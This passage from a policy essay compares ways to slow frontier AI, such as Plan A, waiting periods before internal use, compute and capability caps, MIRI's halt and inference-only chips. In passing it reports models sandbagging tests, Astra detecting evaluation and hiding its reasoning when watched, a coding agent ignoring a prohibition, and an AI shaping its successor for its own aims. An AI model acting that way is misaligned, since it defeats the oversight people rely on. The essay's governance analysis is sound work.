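3. The winner agrees a verified slowdown with China that bans runaway self-improvement. Officials trace nearly all AI chips, and each country's auditors can inspect the other's licensed data centres.
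4. During the 2030s, companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, while researchers work on alignment.
5. In 2040, developers build superintelligence.

| | AI 2027, slowdown branch | AI 2040, Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the slowdown | Leaked evidence that a model is misaligned | An election dominated by AI, then a deal with China |
| When it starts | After AI has taken over nearly all AI research | Before a runaway acceleration |
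| Who slows down | One American company | Developers in the United States, China and other countries |
| How long it delays superintelligence | About four months | Ten years |
| Who develops the most advanced AI | One merged American project and one Chinese project | Many companies in many countries |
| What outsiders can see | Very little | Everything except the models' weights |

A ten-year delay leaves time to recover from mistakes. If researchers spent four months on an alignment method that failed, they would use up the whole delay in AI 2027 but only about 3% of the delay in AI 2040. The deal also removes the pressure that makes OpenBrain speed up again. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as arms control that lets both countries take the time they need, because neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners. In Axios' *First look*,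 Kokotajlo says that publishing almost everything would let outside groups "check the AI company's homework".

Plan A slows AI development without stopping it. In a passage that a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Governments and workers would therefore still have to adjust to enormous changes.

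The timetable is weak because it depends on an election. The plan has no capability threshold that would start the slowdown earlier, and whoever wins in 2028 takes office in January 2029. That leaves about a year to reach a deal before superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner, so by his forecast the deal could come too late.

### Objections to Plan A

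Some critics want a much longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades. AI 2040 includes a similar option, Plan S, and one of its authors at the AI Futures Project conceded in an online discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant said the group prefers a shorter delay because it expects any treaty to break down eventually. A 25-year halt would be of little use if the treaty lasted only ten years.

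Others object that Plan A holds back better algorithms but lets the stock of chips keep growing. This could create an overhang, a build-up of hardware or methods that causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. If somebody found a much more efficient training method in 2036, developers could immediately use it on far more chips than exist today. One participant would prefer to restrict chips and let research on algorithms continue, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

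Another critic wants to make it a crime to spread advanced AI research, because a sufficiently good algorithm could make even modest hardware dangerous. The author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but did not rule out a ban if it had enough political support. Secrecy might also undermine the treaty. If only the American and Chinese governments knew an efficient method, either could use it in secret, and no outside researchers could warn the public.

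The politics may be even harder. A reader of the announcement argued that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government convinced of the danger would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. When Axios raised the political obstacles, Kokotajlo answered that it is worth recommending a good policy even to people who will probably ignore it. He later told Lawfare that the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared after the plan, had encouraged him.

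Kokotajlo recommends that anyone with a plan for AI write it out as a scenario, because many plans turn out to be unrealistic when someone works through how they would happen. He has found a fault in his own scenario, AI 2040, in which almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks serious American rules should come first, because they would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely.

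## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

The United States could require developers to wait before using a new model to help improve future ones. This is among the simplest rules it could adopt before any deal with China, and Anthropic has promised to try a short waiting period. During the wait, the developer can test the new model while its researchers keep using older ones.

The rule applies to internal deployment. As METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a model can do harm before its public release through misuse, misalignment or the theft of its weights. Delaying only the public release does not address these risks. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer who is sceptical of the company. During such a delay, a company can keep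 using the model for its own research while outsiders judge the state of AI by weaker models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore advises against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

### The waiting period in Amodei's legislative plan

Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period on 30 November, in an early outline of a law on frontier AI. Amodei based the outline on five principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes many of the details:

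1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents that it causes.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A waiting period would keep companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement.
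5. **Pacing the frontier.** Capability gates would hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, provided it followed a defined procedure. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

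Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and testing but doubts that anyone knows how to write requirements that a determined company could not game. A waiting period is harder to game because the dates when a company trained and used a model are matters of fact. But the rule also requires judging whether a piece of work counts as improving future models.

Amodei arrived at the waiting period while looking for a line between harmless and dangerous uses of AI in AI research. For years, companies have used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei thinks the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation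 loop". In a nuclear reactor, control rods absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

### Four versions of the rule

Anthropic's trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Two other designs predate his essay. Anna Wang, writing in a personal capacity, published one on 11 November in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). The AI Futures Project published the other in August in *How to pace the US frontier*.

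| Rule | When the clock starts | What it blocks | What it exempts | Who can lengthen the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial: 14 days | When training ends | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Alignment, security and safety work | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law: 60 to 90 days at first | When training ends | Use of the model to make future frontier models more capable | Apparently every other use | A qualified government agency |
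| Wang's design: 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When the developer files a fingerprint of the weights with an auditor | All internal use | Safety testing, further training of the same model, and emergencies that the auditor approves | A legislative body |
| AI Futures Project's rule: about nine months | When training ends | Doing AI research or assisting with it | Perhaps testing, safety research and monitoring | The government |

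The fingerprint in Wang's design is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the exact weights. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The auditor can therefore confirm which version existed on which day without holding the model. If a developer files the hash of a new version every Monday and the wait is 60 days, staff get nothing new for the first 60 days. After that, they get a new version every week, but each one is two months old.

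Wang would let the developer keep training during the waiting period. If the wait also stopped further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and the delay would create an overhang of better methods. The emergency exception applies only when a harmful model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained a version that could counter it. The auditor may then release that checkpoint early, solely for that purpose, and the body that sets the rules must then confirm or revoke the permission.

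The nine-month rule is stricter mainly because it is longer. The AI Futures Project expects companies would release models to the public before using them for AI research, the reverse of what happens now. Governments and the public would then see what a model can do before it helps build a better one. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI doing research is capable enough to sabotage it, or to shape the next model to serve its own aims, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027.

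However, early release creates a loophole. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish waiting periods that apply only to the developer's own staff from those that also apply to outside users. If a waiting period applied only to the developer, a rival could use the new model for AI research from the day of its release. The developer could also pay an outside firm for training data generated with the model. The AI Futures Project identified the same workaround when it considered limits on compute, and proposed banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

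### How much time one wait gains

If each model has to help build the next, a waiting period limits how quickly generations can follow one another. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. A nine-month wait allows four in three years. The actual numbers would be lower because training also takes time. A waiting period would also prevent the runaway growth Ord describes, because the time between generations could no longer shrink towards zero.

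But research doesn't stop while the new model waits. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new model makes it three times as fast. In 60 days, the old model delivers 120 days of ordinary progress, while the new one would have delivered 180. At the new speed, the company makes up the missing 60 days of progress in 20 days. The wait has therefore cost it 20 days, not 60. In general, if w is the length of the wait:

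delay = w × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

At the same speeds, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the new model is only 5% faster than the old one, a 60-day wait delays research by about three days. If it is three times as fast, the delay is 40 days. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the rule slows research most when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will ever accelerate its own development would lose little by accepting the rule.

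A step from 2 to 3 is a plausible difference between a two-month-old model and a new one. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on its capability index, or nearly five points in 60 days. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point raises productivity by 9%, so five points would raise it by about 50%, the same ratio as 3 to 2, if the two indices are comparable. A 14-day-old model would be only about one point behind, a difference of about 10%. These figures are probably too high, since they rest on self-reports and research also depends on experiments. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration.

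A wait could nevertheless decide whether people respond in time. Take the earlier example of a twelve-month warning and a four-month response. Suppose a new model shows the warning sign on the day its training ends, and that using it would raise the speed of research from twice to four times what it would be without AI. With no wait, people have three months to respond. A 14-day wait still leaves them about three weeks short, a 60-day wait gives them just the four months they need, and a 90-day wait gives them two weeks to spare. If the old model already made research three times as fast, even a 90-day wait would leave them a week short.

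### How the delays add up

A later model arrives late both because its developer had to wait and because the models that helped build it were late. The table uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. It follows eight successive models, each of which takes 360 days of ordinary research to build. The current model makes research twice as fast, and each new one multiplies the speed by 1.5. For simplicity, the table assumes that training takes no time.

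| Successor | Days to build with no wait | Days to build with a 60-day wait | Total delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 0 days |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 20 days |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 40 days |
| 4 | 53 | 73 | 60 days |
| 5 | 36 | 53 | 78 days |
| 6 | 24 | 38 | 92 days |
| 7 | 16 | 31 | 107 days |
| 8 | 11 | 24 | 120 days |

With a two-month wait for each model, the eighth successor arrives four months late, much less than the fourteen months that seven full waits would take. From the fifth successor onwards, research goes so fast that a company can finish a model before the previous one has cleared its wait, so no model can help build its immediate successor. Progress still accelerates, but the eighth successor takes 24 days to build instead of 11. People also have about twice as long to examine each model, though 24 days is still very little time.

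Gould and Bostock reached a similar figure using the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of how AI might automate its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They attribute the small effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two.

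Lifland estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. He also assumed, generously, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major new models, companies could use the smaller improvements immediately and the delay would be shorter.

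The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same group's model, so any errors in it would affect both. The model allows for fast acceleration, which is when a waiting period has the greatest effect. If progress is slower, the rule will gain less time but will also be less necessary.

The results also suggest that longer waits bring diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule but by 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months. That is about twice the upper end of Amodei's initial range, although his agency could extend the wait "substantially". The AI Futures Project's nine months are closer to what his stated aim requires.

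### What testers can do in the meantime

Besides delaying superintelligence, a waiting period gives testers time with a new model before it can influence its successor. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day wait includes only ten business days. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. A 60-day wait would have left time for that work and for a second round of testing after OpenAI had fixed what METR found.

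Wang expects testing to take longer as models improve. Some problems appear only when a model works on a long task, builds up a memory or cooperates with many copies of itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. If a fault shows up only after a week of continuous work, testers can find it, change the model and check the change once within 14 days. Within 60 days, they could repeat this several times. Developers can save some time by testing checkpoints during training, but the finished model may behave differently.

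None of the fixed waits requires the model to pass a test. Under Anthropic's trial, the model can start AI research on the fifteenth day even if testers find something alarming on the thirteenth, unless the company decides otherwise. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could block the model's internal use, so the wait would give officials time to gather evidence and follow the required procedure, though two weeks would probably be too short.

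### When a model counts as new

Anthropic's trial applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Neither sets a numerical threshold. Suppose a regulator counted a gain of five points on the capability index as significant. A company improving at Anthropic's recent pace, about one point every two weeks, would never have to wait if it released a new version every two weeks and compared each one only with the version before.

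Wang closes this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. After about nine weeks, the small gains would add up to five points, and the rule would then cover the whole model family. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was not covered would face a penalty. Wang also wants a minimum level of capability, so that the rule doesn't cover the many weak and harmless models that companies train.

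Such a comparison depends on accurate test scores, but a developer would benefit from low ones and could even train a model to underperform on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, or by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of such training. An age limit avoids most of the problem, because auditors need to know only when training ended.

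The end of training is not always obvious either. If the waiting period began when the main training run ended, it could be over before the finished version existed. Wang's hash avoids this too, since every changed version has a new hash and must go through its own waiting period.

A company can also get more research from a model that has already finished its waiting period. Engineers can reduce the compute it needs, so that more copies run on the same chips, or give it better tools. Both changes raise the old speed in the formula and shorten the delay. A rule about new weights doesn't prevent this, and a long wait would give companies more reason to do it.

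### Safety research or capability research

The exemption for safety work is harder to define than the start of the waiting period. Suppose that during the wait a new model looks for security flaws in Anthropic's training software and finds a bug that attackers could exploit. Fixing the bug also makes training 3% faster. The trial allows this work because it is security research, but it also helps the company build the next model sooner. A better method of finding deceptive answers in training data could likewise both improve safety and speed up development.

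Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count all work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. They concede that they cannot give a crisp definition and that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt category to make large capability gains. By that standard, the security repair could go ahead if its 3% gain were an isolated case, but a programme that produced such gains every week could not.

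Anthropic decides for itself where to draw the line, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can neither see where that line is nor check that the company waited the full 14 days. The Tech Trenches author also reports that one of the coding agents he runs under written instructions twice ignored a prohibition written in capitals. A developer can deny the new model access to the company's training code until the wait is over, instead of relying on instructions. Reassuring outsiders is harder, because it would take an embedded evaluator or an auditor with access to the records.

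Another answer is to make exempt work public. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving some compute for safety research whose code and results the company must normally publish, and banning AI safety research on the rest. A company that used the reserved compute to improve its models would then pay for improvements its rivals could also use. But companies would hesitate to use their best secret methods in work they had to publish, so the safety research might not apply to their most advanced models.

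Exempting only testing, as in Wang's design, would be simpler but would give up a possible benefit to safety research. Under Anthropic's version, the best model spends its first two weeks on safety while only older models work on capabilities. Over 60 or 90 days, that could give safety research a useful head start, but it would also hand that research to the model people have had the least time to examine. A sensible compromise would let the new model begin with tasks whose results people can check, such as finding bugs, but keep it from designing its successor's training until the tests are complete.

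### Whether to begin with fourteen days

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step. Anthropic may lengthen it over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei also argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation of models.

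The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of the offer left him almost speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond anyone's control, and that all research stopped during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He called these assumptions optimistic, and the second is far too generous to Anthropic. If research continued on older models at two thirds of the speed possible with the new ones, the six waits would gain only 28 days.

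He also criticises Amodei for recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopting it only if competitors do too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei disagrees that Anthropic is on such a course. He believes that people can build AI safely and says the company would stop if it concluded otherwise. Even if he is right, a long wait would be useful because it would give the company time to discover that a particular model was not safe.

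The short wait has some support from people who want much more. Lifland calls its effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. He estimates that keeping the wait in place throughout the acceleration would gain weeks, whereas Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run gains only two or three days. Wang would also start with a short wait, of 10 days, and lengthen it as models became harder to test.

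No company has yet operated under such a rule. By trying it, Anthropic could find out how often staff disagree about what counts as safety work, how many versions qualify as new, and how much the wait slows its research. The wait is only a few days per model, so Anthropic can reasonably test the rule before Congress writes a law. The trial will be much less useful to legislators if Anthropic keeps the results to itself. It could publish when each wait began and ended, how many exemptions it granted, and why it granted them, without revealing how it trains its models.

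A cap on compute for capability research could also gain time. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting such research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Lifland and Dean consider such a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, while Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block internal use. Politics aside, Lifland and Dean would use both a cap and a waiting period, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect as models become more capable.

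## Limits on compute, training and capability growth

A waiting period still lets a developer use all its chips for research with its older models. Other proposals restrict the research itself. The mildest would change how a company divides its chips between customers and research, and the strictest would stop the training of new frontier models worldwide for a decade or longer.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI progress to better chips, larger and longer training runs, and better algorithms. Limiting one of these inputs gives developers a reason to work harder on the others, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on which inputs it leaves unrestricted.

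### Dividing a company's compute

The AI Futures Project's August plan would require frontier companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. A company with a million chips could then use only 50,000 to make its models more capable. Those chips would have to cover final training runs, experiments and any AI researchers working on capabilities. The limit would be looser in practice, because safety research also turns up methods that make models more capable. The group models this as a further 5% of compute, or another 50,000 chips in the example.

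A rule that caps the percentage of compute a company can use for capability research leaves the company free to look for better algorithms and buy more chips. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its compute for capability research and the rule cuts this to 5%. If its stock of chips triples every year, capability research will have as many chips as before after about 27 months. The percentage would therefore need regular tightening, a problem that a limit on the number of chips would avoid.

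The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to track progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the minimums. If models still improved too fast, raising the customers' share from 70% to 73% would cut capability research in the example from 50,000 chips to 20,000. The safety requirement would start at about 5% of compute, so companies would do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities instead. The government would raise the requirement towards 25% once that compute was producing useful safety research.

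If the customers' share rises to 100%, the rule becomes a pause, and any chip that isn't serving customers has to stand idle. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation, and would use it as a stopgap while officials set up something less drastic. Some progress would continue during the pause, because companies could prepare training data in advance and engineers could find more efficient ways to run existing models.

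Another drawback of a fixed percentage is that most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have those months later, when going too fast is more dangerous and better AI can help with safety research.

### Capping how fast capability may grow

A capability-growth cap would let developers use whatever chips and methods they liked, but their best model's score on an agreed index could rise by no more than a set amount each year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei as calling for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which could mean a rule of this kind. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when AI threatens to overwhelm institutions, but he complains that nobody knows how to do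 this in practice.

A cap of 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index would return Anthropic's progress to its pace before the recent doubling. The cap would still work if someone discovered a much more efficient training method, because a developer could then reach the cap with fewer chips but could not exceed it.

Enforcing the cap would require very precise scores. A cap of 15 points a year allows a gain of less than four points a quarter, and one or two test results may not be precise enough to confirm a change that small. A developer also cannot know a model's score before training it at least partway, so a run could exceed the limit by accident. The rule would have to specify whether the company must then delete the model, lock it away or wait.

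Developers could get around the limit by improving abilities that the index doesn't measure, or by training a model to underperform on the tests. They could also save up new methods and use them as soon as the limit rose. An average score might stay within the limit even if a model became much better at AI research and no better at anything else. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing the index on dangerous abilities, including AI research, and adding private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

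### Capability gates

Amodei would limit only "unchecked" progress, so his capability gates allow faster progress if somebody checks it first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under his proposed law, an authority could stop the training or deployment of a model that failed to meet a gate's standards. For example, before training a model further, a developer might have to show that its monitors catch almost every planted attempt at sabotage.

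No inputs are restricted until a model reaches the gate. Even then, the developer can experiment with smaller models and run older ones. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier and broader version, in which all developers would pause certain work if one of them found a danger, until they had analysed it and taken adequate precautions.

Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. The run is now due to start in January 2027, but Anthropic says it will extend the postponement if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. Small-scale research continues in the meantime.

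According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thinks limits on training compute, or on using AI to improve AI, may be easier to get around than assessments of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Astra gives some reason to doubt this. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

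A law on capability gates would have to specify who bears the burden of proof in such a case. Astra would have had to wait if the developer had to prove that the model was safe, but OpenAI could have gone ahead if the authority had to prove that it was dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would replace the list of safety properties with an estimate of overall risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. The group uses 40% to illustrate the level of risk the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% if development continued at full speed. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion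 chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit would encourage precautions that a speed limit would not. For example, companies could agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, because this would lower everyone's risk score. But the AI Futures Project concedes that existing outside assessments do not include risk scores, that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the subjective scores to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute would make it harder for a government to favour or punish particular companies.

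### Caps on training compute

Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed the same figure for a US law in June, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers may cross these thresholds if they accept extra duties, whereas a cap would forbid larger runs.

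A cap on the size of each training run still lets developers run any number of smaller experiments, improve their algorithms and use existing models. Its effect also depends on which phases of training it counts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that most major AI regulation relied on the belief that progress comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and that recent events had already undermined this belief. Developers could respond to a cap on pretraining alone by shifting compute to reinforcement learning. Even if the cap covered all training, they could still use more compute by running a finished model for longer on each question.

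Better methods would also weaken the cap every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Suppose governments freeze the largest permitted run at 10^26 FLOP and methods keep improving at that rate:

| Years after the freeze | Largest permitted run | Gain from better methods | Equivalent run with the original methods |
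|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^26 FLOP | 9 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | 27 | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

Effective compute still triples each year. If training compute had also been tripling before the freeze, effective compute would have been growing ninefold a year, so developers would now need two years to make the progress they used to make in one. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, reaching about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

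Automated AI research could cancel even the halving in the pace of progress. If automated researchers doubled the pace at which methods improve, better methods alone would bring a ninefold gain each year, as much as methods and compute together brought before the freeze. A cap that also restricted experiments would make this less likely, but how much less depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, which is still unsettled.

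Methods can also improve in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Lowering the limit each year would not prevent such a jump, and officials might have little warning.

### MIRI's draft agreement for a full halt

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) try to close this gap in their draft agreement by restricting research as well as training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these limits:

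- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no training.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** training only with the coalition's approval and under its monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** no approval or monitoring.
- **More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place:** only in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The 10^24 limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. A group of 16 H100s, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second, would need about two years to reach the limit.

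The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but consider it necessary, because progress in algorithms could eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary consumer computers. Training runs between the two thresholds could use only approved methods. People could still run existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars.

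Developers and governments would have a strong incentive to do forbidden research in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how someone might test new methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them on a larger, monitored one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the monitored training, but they would miss a project that did both its research and its training in hidden data centres.

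The draft dates from November 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It focuses on training and has no controls on inference, but they warned that governments would need such controls once AI could substantially automate AI development, because existing models could then search for algorithms that need less hardware. Since Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, an agreement signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models may work on.

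The halt has no fixed end. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. But they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

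US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would still need a test for when to stop developers before they build a superintelligence. The MIRI draft uses the amount of computation as its test, although nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires.

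### Replacing chips that can train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes enforcing the halt through hardware. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training requires a chip to calculate how each of a model's weights should change, but inference doesn't, so a chip can run models efficiently while being practically useless for training them. Some designs could run only approved models.

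Inference-only chips would gradually replace existing chips. Until then, governments would have to register most training chips and check how their owners used them. Fithian and Holliday suggest a pause of about ten years, and assume that the United States and China both want one if each can be sure the other is complying.

The plan depends on how few companies can supply the equipment for making advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML produces about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. By contrast, parts for enriching uranium generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.

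A chip can even carry the weights of one particular model in its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip from the company Taalas that permanently contains a small Meta model. Taalas claims that the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though no independent tests had confirmed this when the article appeared in March. Few customers want such a chip while better models keep arriving, but a pause would remove that drawback. Users could still adapt the model to some extent, because the chip accepts small sets of additional weights.

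Inference-only chips limit the hardware available for training but do not limit research on algorithms. They could run enormous numbers of AI systems doing that research. Being unable to test ideas by training new models on these chips would slow the systems considerably, but they could still study old results and propose methods for someone to try on a hidden cluster or after the pause.

The ten-year estimate therefore depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, as three members of the group acknowledge in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Fithian says training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, about 400 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after five years, and two chips could after ten. A shortage of training chips should slow these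 gains, but it would have to slow them a great deal for the plan to last a decade.

Mint would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. This would reduce the harm to science but allow some progress in training methods. The MIRI draft's ban on research protects better against leakage but is much more intrusive.

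### What the brakes cost and how easy they are to undo

| Brake | What it stops | What it costs | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation minimums | Most training and experiments that make models more capable | Slower improvement, though companies keep their income from customers | Very easy: companies reassign their chips |
| Capability-growth cap | Models that exceed a rising ceiling | Companies must hold back better models they could have built | Very easy: developers can use the methods they have saved up |
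| Capability gate | Further training or use of a model without evidence of safety | Little if the evidence is ready, but possibly the model's whole value if it is not | Easy: an official accepts the evidence or relaxes the standard |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs above a set size | The abilities that only larger runs would bring | Fairly easy: a larger run takes months |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Frontier training and research towards superintelligence | The benefits of better AI, some freedom of research, and the US lead | Fairly easy: the chips still exist |
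| Inference-only chips | Frontier training on nearly all hardware | The benefits of better AI, plus the cost of replacing the chips | Hard: factories must make training chips again |

A limit that is easy to reverse does less damage if the fears behind it prove wrong, but it is easy to abandon under pressure. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness in their draft. Because existing chips would remain, a country that left the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

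Inference-only chips would give governments some of that protection without depriving people of today's AI. But if researchers found a reliable alignment method in the third year, the world would have few chips to use it with. Larger scientific preserves would make it easier to resume development safely, but they would also make it easier for the host government to break the agreement.

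## Verifying a slowdown

If Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to stop training new models in January, each would want proof that the other had stopped. The proof needed depends on whether a developer claims that it has stopped a training run, that it is not using a model for capability research, or that its models have stopped becoming more capable. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, Anthropic has postponed its next big training run, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

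| Claim | What an outsider can observe | How a developer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A training run has stopped | Power use, traffic between chips, job logs, new checkpoints | Move the run to an undeclared site |
| Nobody is using a model for capability research | Staff accounts, requests to AI agents, logs of small experiments | Label the work as safety research or customer service |
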